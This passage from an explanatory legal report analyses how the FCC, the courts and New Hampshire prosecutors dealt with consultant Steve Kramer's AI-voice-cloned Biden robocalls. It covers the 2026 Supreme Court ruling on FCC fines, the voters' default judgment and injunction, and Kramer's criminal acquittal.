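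The law firm DLA Piper pointed out that the same commissioners often issue the notice and then vote on the fine. It noted that the SEC can take its penalty cases to federal court, while the FCC cannot. Peter Karanjia, a partner at the firm and a former FCC general counsel, warned that applying *Jarkesy* to the FCC could therefore stop it from fining anyone.

### The carriers' appeals

The cases that settled the question were about phone customers' location data, not robocalls. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect that data. The carriers had sold it through intermediaries to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. According to news reports, a Missouri sheriff had used one of those services to get location data after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant.

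All four carriers paid their fines and then appealed, because everyone involved understood that they had to pay before an appeals court would hear them. They argued that they should have had a jury. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T and threw out its fine, reasoning that the FCC would already have "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" by the time the Justice Department sued. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine, and the D.C. Circuit upheld those on T-Mobile and Sprint. Both courts thought the prospect of a full trial before the government could collect was enough.

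On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment requires a jury before a person's legal obligations are finally settled, but does not say at what stage. An FCC order does not settle them, because it creates no duty to pay:

- The agency cannot seize a person's assets or put a lien on their property.
- There is no penalty for failing to pay.
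- The agency may not hold an unpaid fine against someone in its other proceedings, although it may look again at the facts behind it.
- At a trial, the government must prove its case from the beginning, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all".

The SEC's penalties differed because the agency could garnish wages to collect them. If it did go to court, no jury would decide whether the person had broken the law.

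The carriers also argued that the system pressured them unfairly, because they could either pay and get an appeal in which judges deferred to the agency's findings, or refuse and wait for a trial that might never happen. Roberts replied that the right to a jury applies to lawsuits, so someone the government never sues has lost nothing. He compared the carriers to a defendant who complains that the prosecutor dropped the charges.

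The FCC's finding stays on the public record even if the Justice Department does nothing, and the person named cannot make the government sue. The department's inaction is therefore less of a relief than dropped criminal charges usually are. Roberts thought the damage to a company's reputation was too uncertain to matter.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the Court about the law but dissented because the government had misled the carriers. The FCC had told them that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. After they had paid more than $100 million, the government argued for the first time that the FCC's orders were not binding. Thomas would have given the carriers another chance to respond. The majority left open whether they could get a refund.

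The order against Kramer contains the same words and states that he "IS LIABLE FOR A MONETARY FORFEITURE". Roberts read the statute's phrase "shall be liable" as authorizing a lawsuit, not as requiring anyone to pay immediately. Kramer does not have to pay unless the Justice Department sues him and wins, although Rosenworcel said "we will find you and you will pay" when she announced his fine.

The ruling answered the question Simington had wanted the FCC to study, though he had left the commission by then. The agency can keep issuing fines in the usual way, as long as it accepts that people can ignore them until the government wins in court. Radio & Television Business Report's *SCOTUS To Judge If FCC Fines Are Perfectly Fine* describes a series of similar dissents in his last months at the FCC, including one over ESPN's apparent misuse of emergency tones.

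### What a suit against Kramer would involve

The Supreme Court's reasoning should apply to Kramer, because the forfeitures it considered began with a notice of apparent liability, as his did. If the Justice Department sued him, he could ask for a jury, and the government would have to prove every element of the spoofing charge. The trial would start afresh, so his silence in 2024 should not count against him.

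The government would have good evidence in Kramer's emails, the call records and his own admissions. His acquittal on the New Hampshire charges would not prevent a federal civil suit, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction, but it shows that jurors may not see his conduct as the FCC did.

Kramer could also raise legal arguments that some courts would previously have refused to hear. Thomas listed several decisions in which judges would not let people challenge the FCC's view of the law in a collection suit. The majority wrote in a footnote, citing *McLaughlin*, that people can make such challenges. Kramer could therefore argue for the literal reading of "knowingly", under which the caller ID service has to know that the number is false. A judge would probably reject that reading, because it would let most spoofers escape liability, but would have to consider it without treating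 the FCC's rule as binding.

Kramer might also be able to challenge the amount of the fine. Some courts had reviewed the amount only for reasonableness, but Thomas wrote that it would be at issue in a proper new trial. Kramer could then dispute both the $1,000 starting point and the doubling. The government could respond that the legal maximum is seven times what it fined him per call.

### Fining people who hold no license

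AT&T and Verizon told the Supreme Court that no company in their position wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". They deal with the FCC regularly and expect to continue, and they have shareholders and more than enough money to pay. A political consultant who hires someone else to make robocalls holds no FCC license that the agency could refuse to renew. The rule against using an unpaid fine in other FCC proceedings gives him little protection, because he is unlikely to have any such proceedings.

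The Congressional Research Service expects that more people may now refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. It notes that lawsuits are expensive and that a company may still pay to protect its reputation. Someone like Kramer has little reason to pay on either ground. Most of the cost of a lawsuit arises only if the government sues, and seven months before the FCC fined him, he had already admitted making the calls.

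According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), the ruling makes the Justice Department more important to the FCC's work. The department has its own priorities and limited staff, and it can decline a case even when the FCC has found a violation. Some commentators think the extra work may be small. That could well be true of carriers, which will often prefer to settle, but is less likely for robocallers.

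People without licenses ignored FCC fines long before 2026. The Olenicks, who operated an unlicensed radio station in Texas, responded to a penalty by writing "We decline your offer" and accusing the FCC of mail fraud. The penalty had gone unpaid for four years by the time the Justice Department sued, according to WGBH's *U.S. Sues Operators of Pirate Texas Station Known as Alex Jones Radio* (2018).

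The FCC also fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million over thousands of racist robocalls. He did not pay, and the Justice Department sued him in Montana, as Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller* reports. The FCC cited his case as a model for Kramer's because it had used the same $1,000 base and multiplied it by the number of calls it had verified. The government has therefore sued at least once to collect a spoofing fine calculated this way.

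### What the collection record suggests about deterrence

The lawyers' remark that the Justice Department doesn't pursue most forfeitures is the broadest evidence here about collection. But the lawyers expected the courts to reject the FCC's procedure, and their remark isn't a count. It also covers every kind of FCC fine, from toy commercials to pirate radio, so it doesn't show what share of robocall fines the government has collected. Still, the individual cases fit it. The four carriers paid about $196 million without waiting for a lawsuit, while Rhodes and the Olenicks paid nothing until the government sued, and there is no sign that Kramer has paid.

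If most fines go uncollected, they will have less effect on people who know it. In June 2023 the FCC fined Wohl and Burkman more than $5 million over robocalls meant to discourage voting. Seven months later Kramer, who had been buying robocalls since 2010, sent his own. The earlier fine clearly did not deter him, though one case can't show how many other people it deterred.

Kramer may not have thought about the fine, since he believed nobody could trace the calls. For people who don't expect to be caught, faster tracing might be a stronger deterrent than larger fines.

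Raising a fine also has no further effect once it exceeds what the person owns. If Kramer can't pay $6 million, raising the fine to the legal maximum of $134.8 million would make no difference to him. The FCC reasoned similarly in its spoofing cases that a rate above $1,000 a call was unlikely to work better. More lawsuits would probably deter callers better than higher rates, because a smaller fine is a credible threat if the government regularly collects it.

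An unpaid order is still useful. The Justice Department needs the order before it can sue for the money, and the FCC's investigation put Kramer's emails and admissions on the public record. Judge McAuliffe relied on the agency's account of how the calls had passed between companies when he let the voters' suit go forward.

### The arguments for and against these fines

Speed is part of the FCC's case for fining Kramer. It issued its order eight months after the calls, before the November election and before the New Hampshire prosecution came to trial. Gomez thought the threat to the democratic process called for a strong response. John Formella, New Hampshire's attorney general, predicted that the fine would send "a strong deterrent signal". The agency's enforcement chief, Loyaan Egal, told the commissioners that Kramer had chosen his victims deliberately and rejected his claim that he wanted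 to warn people about AI.

Andrew Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, a communications policy group, argued in 2024 that FCC commissioners should enforce the law as it stood and not guess whether a court might later find it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court's ruling proved him right about the result, but it upheld the fines by treating them as less powerful than the FCC had claimed.

The critics' objections about fairness are weaker in Kramer's case than in others. Letting the same officials accuse and judge people is troubling, especially when the facts are in dispute or a rule is unclear, as Lingo said it was. Sinclair complained of punitive fines for accidental mistakes that it had reported itself. Kramer made his calls deliberately, admitted what he had done, and did not use his chance to answer the notice.

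The more important objection for robocalls is that an uncollected fine mostly just publicizes the violation. Congress could let the FCC file its own collection suits, one option the Congressional Research Service describes for agencies that depend on the Justice Department. The FCC would still have to persuade a jury, but it would no longer need the Justice Department to bring the case. It would also have to pay lawyers to pursue people who may have little money to collect.

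The FCC also has tools that don't depend on anyone paying a fine. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to U.S. phone numbers, partly to reduce scam robocalls (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Its 2024 warning that other companies could refuse Lingo's traffic worked similarly. Such measures can quickly cut off a phone company that carries illegal calls, but a consultant who loses one calling company can hire another.

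## The voters' lawsuit and the criminal trial

FCC fines go to the government, so people who wanted compensation for the New Hampshire calls had to sue. On 14 March 2024, seven weeks after the primary, the League's national and state organizations and three voters, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich, sued Kramer, Life and Lingo in federal court. They added Voice Broadcasting in May. Meanwhile, New Hampshire was preparing to prosecute Kramer over the same calls. He contested the criminal charges and won, but lost the civil suit, which he had ignored.

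### The four claims and the right to bring them

The plaintiffs relied on two federal laws and two state ones:

| Law | What it forbids | Fixed award to each voter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, § 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or trying to | None |
| TCPA, § 227(b) | Calling homes with an artificial or recorded voice without consent | $500 a violation |
| RSA 664:14-a | Sending a recorded political message that does not name its sponsor and payer | $1,000 |
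| RSA 664:14-b | Misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call | $1,000 |

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Judge McAuliffe rejected the companies' argument that the three voters lacked standing. On the Voting Rights Act claim, he reasoned that § 11(b) also covers attempts. He wrote in March 2025 that the attempt to suppress their votes was "clumsy and unsuccessful", but that this did not protect the people behind it.

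The League's standing was "a much closer call". In 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something it dislikes. The League relied on *Havens Realty* (1982), in which a housing group could sue a landlord for lying to the group's Black employees about which apartments were available, because the lies had interfered with its counseling of people looking for homes. McAuliffe thought the League was in a similar position, because it advises people about voting and had to correct the false information in the calls.

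Some of the League's evidence, such as training staff to track fake robocalls and planning to add warnings to its printed material, looks a lot like the spending that the Supreme Court had found insufficient for standing. Its work with misled voters is better evidence. McAuliffe also stressed that the League was challenging private lawbreaking and not a government policy, but the Supreme Court's warning covered any "defendant's action". He could have avoided deciding whether the League had standing, since one plaintiff with standing is enough for a claim to proceed. The League's standing became more important later, when the court had to decide whether an injunction should apply outside New Hampshire.

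### What the Voting Rights Act added

The claim under § 227(b) would have been the same if the recording had urged people to vote, because the subsection covers the voice used and the lack of consent. The § 11(b) claim required the court to consider what the message told people and how they would understand it.

Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the call was misinformation "at most", which § 11(b) does not prohibit. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), which filed a brief supporting them, added that the complaint did not describe anyone who had felt threatened. McAuliffe answered with a test from the New York litigation over Wohl and Burkman's robocall. The test is whether a reasonable recipient who knew the context would take the message as a threat of injury, physical or not, meant to deter people from voting.

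He found two threats in the recording: that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November or have it count for less, and that voting on Tuesday would hurt Biden's chances of re-election. The first is a much better example of a threat, because losing a vote injures the voter. Campaigns routinely tell people that their vote will help the other side, and a court that treated this as a threat would put a good deal of ordinary political speech at risk. Even the claim about November is milder than Wohl and Burkman's warnings about arrest and debt collectors.

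Section 11(b) therefore covers deception only when the false statement gives voters something to fear. If the cloned voice had told people that their polling place had moved, many might have missed the vote, but it would be hard to call the message a threat. The law doesn't mention imitation, but the clone helped the plaintiffs' case because people are more likely to believe a warning about losing their vote if it seems to come from the president.

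The federal government supported the plaintiffs on the law without taking a side on the facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) argues that robocalls can violate § 11(b), and that a plaintiff need not prove that anyone stayed home or that the caller had a particular "subjective purpose or intent". On that view, Kramer's explanation that he wanted to warn the country about AI would be no defense. It could help him slightly under the New York test, which refers to threats "intended to deter" voters.

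The Justice Department's lawyers also addressed whether private citizens can sue under § 11(b). Congress expressly allowed the U.S. attorney general to enforce it but did not mention anyone else. A court can infer a private right to sue if Congress wrote the law to protect individuals and meant them to have a remedy. The department argued that § 11(b) protects "any person" who votes, and that the Supreme Court has let private plaintiffs enforce other parts of the act that don't expressly allow them to sue. It added that nearly every court had agreed that private plaintiffs can sue under § 11(b).

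That agreement has since weakened. In May 2025, a federal court in Alabama held that private plaintiffs cannot sue under § 11(b). The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven midwestern and southern states, reached the same conclusion about § 208, on voters who need help voting. It also remarked that the wording of § 11 suggests that Congress left enforcement to the attorney general. In the New Hampshire case, only Lingo and the Coolidge Reagan Foundation had raised the issue. Lingo left the case on the day of McAuliffe's ruling, so McAuliffe did not decide it. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, who later handled the claims against Kramer, assumed "without deciding" that the plaintiffs could sue. If other courts follow the Eighth Circuit's remark, voters who receive a call like this one will be unable to sue under § 11(b) themselves and will depend on the Justice Department to do so.

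### The settlements with the three companies

The plaintiffs settled with the companies in two agreements, according to Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group that represented them. The public filing on Lingo, the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), dated 26 March, shows only that the plaintiffs gave up the right to bring the same claims again and that neither side would pay the other's costs.

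Voice Broadcasting and Life agreed to much more. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which McAuliffe approved on 23 May, commits them to a compliance plan:

- They must have a signed statement from the client for every caller ID number, and a system that checks each campaign's number against it before dialing begins.
- A member of staff must listen to every recorded message and approve or reject the campaign.
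- Staff must have training in how to recognize deceptive messages, repeated for each general and midterm election.
- If a campaign uses a spoofed number, or threatens voters, the companies must cancel the client's contract without a refund, refuse the client's business in future and tell the authorities.

The companies paid no damages. They acknowledged that Kramer's calls "had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of Section 11(b)", but made no such statement about the TCPA. A judge can punish a breach of the judgment as contempt of court. The judgment has no end date, while the main terms of Lingo's decree with the FCC last three years.

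Listening to recordings would not have been enough to stop Kramer, since Voice Broadcasting had already reviewed and edited his. Its staff heard the president's voice tell Democrats not to vote and responded by suggesting an opt-out line. The training and the duty to reject such a campaign are more likely to make a difference. Kramer would also have had to sign a statement about Sullivan's number, though he might have signed a false one, as Life had done for Lingo in 2021. The parties described the plan's goal as avoiding AI-generated or falsely spoofed robocalls, but it requires the companies to cancel a contract only over spoofing or intimidation. A client who showed his own number could therefore still send a cloned-voice message that threatened nobody.

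### The judgment against Kramer

Kramer never answered the complaint. In its *Entry of Default as to Steve Kramer* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found that the plaintiffs had properly served him with both versions of the complaint, and Saint-Marc later referred to his "apparent efforts to avoid service". The plaintiffs first asked for a final judgment against him in September 2024, but the court made them wait while the companies were still contesting the case. They asked again in 2025. Saint-Marc held a hearing on 9 September, which Kramer did not attend, and on 17 October recommended judgment for the plaintiffs on all four claims.

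Kramer did not object to the recommendation within the 14 days allowed. McAuliffe adopted it in an order dated 20 November, 20 months after the suit began. McAuliffe noted that people who fail to object lose their right to appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025).

By defaulting, Kramer had admitted the facts in the complaint, but the court could still check whether they amounted to a violation. Saint-Marc did so briefly. She did not discuss whether a cloned voice is "artificial" under the TCPA or whether the exemption for political calls to landlines applied, and she didn't need to, because nobody was there to dispute either point.

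The judgment is of limited use to later plaintiffs because a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and they have little reason to find an uncontested one persuasive. Still, in the League of Women Voters' statement on the outcome, its director of legal and research, Caren Short, called it a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. McAuliffe's earlier ruling against Voice Broadcasting and Life is more useful to future plaintiffs because lawyers argued both sides, but he decided only that the claims were plausible. He left open who had initiated the calls and whether they were exempt. No court has decided, after hearing both sides, that the New Hampshire calls violated the TCPA.

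### How the court reached $22,500

Saint-Marc awarded each voter $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, or $2,500 in all. She tripled this to $7,500 because she found that Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly. The awards to the three voters totaled $22,500, plus interest from the date of judgment, and the League received no money.

The TCPA supplied only $1,500 of each voter's $7,500, and New Hampshire laws supplied the rest. If a violation was willful or knowing, a judge may increase a TCPA award but must double or triple an award under the state laws.

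Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings as proof that Kramer had acted willfully. They concerned the false caller ID, and a person can know that a number is false without knowing that he needs consent to play a recording. Kramer could have made this argument if he had appeared. At most it would have saved him $1,000 a voter, since the FCC's findings fit the state claim about the origin of the call quite well.

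The three voters sued only for themselves. If everyone who was called had sued under the TCPA and won, the total would have depended on which count of the calls is right:

| People suing under the TCPA alone | Calls | At $500 a call | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three voters | 3 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Everyone, by Life's count of all calls | 9,581 | $4,790,500 | $14,371,500 |
| Everyone, by Lingo's revised count of its share | 13,235 | $6,617,500 | $19,852,500 |

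The tripled totals are more than twice the FCC's $6 million fine. They are upper limits, because calls that never connected may not have given anyone a claim, and the exemption for political calls might defeat claims from people with landlines. Few people will go to court over $500, particularly since the TCPA doesn't make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. People with small claims usually bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A class action would have made less sense against Kramer, who might not be able to pay such a sum, than against companies with money or insurance.

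### The injunction

The plaintiffs also wanted an order barring Kramer from breaking any of the four laws again. Saint-Marc refused because federal rules require an injunction to state specifically what a person may not do, and an order to obey the law would not make that clear. She was especially reluctant to issue one when Kramer wasn't there to discuss its wording. Earlier in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had denied a temporary injunction partly for the same reason.

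Instead, she listed five things that Kramer may never do, anywhere in the United States:

1. Run a deceptive and coercive robocall scheme that intimidates voters or tries to.
2. Use an autodialer, as the TCPA defines it, for election calls with a recording "convincingly altered or manipulated" to make it seem that someone said something they did not, unless that person has consented.
3. Cause a caller ID service to knowingly send misleading information with an election call.
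4. Send a recorded political message that does not name its sponsor and payer within 30 seconds.
5. Knowingly misrepresent the origin of a campaign call.

The last two items apply New Hampshire's rules to Kramer nationwide. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, so Saint-Marc justified the order's reach by citing the needs of the League's national organization. A nationwide order would have been harder to defend if the three New Hampshire voters had been the only plaintiffs.

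Only the second item deals directly with cloned voices. It gives the person imitated a say, which § 227(b) does not, but it is seriously weakened by *Duguid*, after which equipment that dials a stored list generally isn't an autodialer. Kramer had supplied a list, so he could send the same recording in the same way and argue that the item did not apply. He could also make the weaker argument that nobody had "altered" a recording that software had made from scratch. An exact repeat would still break several of the other items, because of the false number and the missing names. If he used his own number and gave his name at the start, the plaintiffs would have to rely mainly on the ban on intimidation and the argument that a cloned voice misrepresents a call's origin.

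### Kramer's refusal to pay

Within days, Kramer said that he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted in the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, and he called the suit a publicity stunt. But the court had put him in default in August 2024, more than nine months before the jury acquitted him. He might have had a better reason for silence then, since prosecutors could have used his answers in the civil case against him, but he did not give that reason, and he had already admitted making the calls.

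He also said that he would not pay the FCC's fine. He does not have to yet, because an FCC order creates no duty to pay until the government wins in court. The voters' court judgment does create a duty to pay it, and they can seek Kramer's assets without waiting for a government department to act. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said that the plaintiffs would consider further steps if he did not pay. Insurance Journal (2025) was still reporting his refusal on 5 December 2025, and there seems to be no later public report that he has paid or that the voters have tried to collect. Collecting $7,500 from someone in another state may cost more than it brings in.

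### The criminal charges

New Hampshire charged Kramer on 23 May 2024, the day the FCC proposed his fine. News reports give the number of charges as either 26 or 22, and both figures are right. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. Each pair of counts concerned one recipient of the call. Five recipients lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack.

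The jury considered 11 counts of each kind, probably because the Merrimack County charges stayed out of the trial. In Belknap Superior Court's *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024), the clerk listed four related cases as consolidated with the Belknap case and two as only cross-referenced. There were also two people in Merrimack County, and the other three counties account for exactly 11. It is not clear what became of the Merrimack charges.

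The felony law, RSA 659:40, III, forbids knowingly trying to deter another person from voting by giving "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds". Unlike § 11(b), it covers lies that contain no threat, so it fits the New Hampshire message better than any of the laws in the civil suit. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison. The misdemeanor law, RSA 666:7-a, applies to anyone who, in a telephone call, "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Each misdemeanor count carried up to a year in jail.

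### The defense and the verdict

The trial began in Laconia on 5 June 2025. Kramer mainly argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, not a real election, and that the voter suppression law didn't apply to it. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar at Biden's request and threatened not to seat the state's delegates.

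Prosecutors had tried to keep this argument out of the trial. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March because the party's actions and Kramer's understanding of them were relevant to his motive and intent, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). But she agreed to tell the jurors that the state had held its presidential primary, as the law defines it, on 23 January 2024, though they did not have to accept this.

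The straw poll argument is legally weak. New Hampshire held the primary under its own statute, and the party's dispute was over what to do with the delegates, whom it eventually seated. Kramer's script called the event the "New Hampshire Presidential Preference Primary". But the argument gave jurors a reason to doubt that Kramer meant to deprive anyone of a vote that counted.

Kramer testified and did not deny making the calls. He said he often got calls from people using AI in campaigns, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he had no regrets and believed he had probably spurred several states to regulate AI.

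On the impersonation charges, the defense argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The first argument shows how badly the law fits cloned voices. Legislators wrote it for callers who claim to be a candidate, but a cloned voice can convey that by its sound alone. Kramer hadn't spoken on the calls, so the state had to argue that he was responsible for a false claim made through someone else's work. The missing name broke the FCC's rule on identifying the caller but helped Kramer in the criminal trial.

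On 13 June the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 counts. A not guilty verdict comes without reasons, so the statement by Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense is a reasonable guess. They may have accepted the straw poll argument, believed that Kramer was sounding an alarm, or had a reasonable doubt about his intent. The verdict doesn't establish that such calls are lawful in New Hampshire, and it sets no precedent for other defendants.

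### Why the acquittal did not protect him in the civil case

Saint-Marc dealt with the acquittal in a footnote. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil plaintiffs need to show only that their account is more likely than not, so a jury can acquit a defendant whom a civil court would find liable on the same evidence. The voters had also sued under different laws. Section 227(b) does not require intent to deter voters, and it applies whether or not a primary has any binding effect. The Voting Rights Act expressly includes primaries in its definition of voting, so the straw poll argument would probably have helped Kramer less there too.

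His best hope in the civil case was to raise the companies' defenses, and he had a reasonable chance with the exemption for political calls. He would have had more trouble with the state law on recorded political messages, because the recording did not say who had paid for it.

### What state attorneys general can do

Besides prosecuting, the state had the option of suing in federal court under § 227(g), which lets a state attorney general sue on behalf of residents over a pattern of calls that violate the TCPA. The state can seek an injunction and the same damages the residents could claim. Section 227(e) also lets states seek penalties for spoofing. The state normally has to notify the FCC first, and the FCC can join the case.

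In such a suit, the state could have claimed $500 for each unlawful call to a resident, without any resident having to hire a lawyer, and would not have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Kramer could have argued that the calls to landlines were exempt, but that defense would not have covered the calls to cell phones or the false number. But a civil suit could not have sent him to prison, and the state would have had the same trouble collecting the money as the FCC.

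In the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), issued on 6 February, Attorney General Formella announced that he was investigating possible violations of the TCPA and of state election and consumer law. The same day, his office ordered Life to stop violating the voter suppression law. In May he charged Kramer only under state election law.

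No attorney general seems to have sued under the TCPA over cloned-voice calls since then. Florida's suit against Smartbiz was based on repeated notices of fraudulent traffic, not on the kind of voice. The attorneys general have mostly sent warnings. Their Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force wrote to Life in February 2024 to remind it of the TCPA and the Truth in Caller ID Act. The task force also sent Lingo a *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025) about its "continued involvement" in suspected illegal robocalls. Lingo received it two weeks after the League dropped its claims against the company, and nearly eight months into its compliance agreement with the FCC.

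The states have put more effort into protecting their own AI laws. In November 2025, the week after the judgment against Kramer, 36 attorneys general, including New Hampshire's, wrote to Congress to oppose any federal law that would override those laws.
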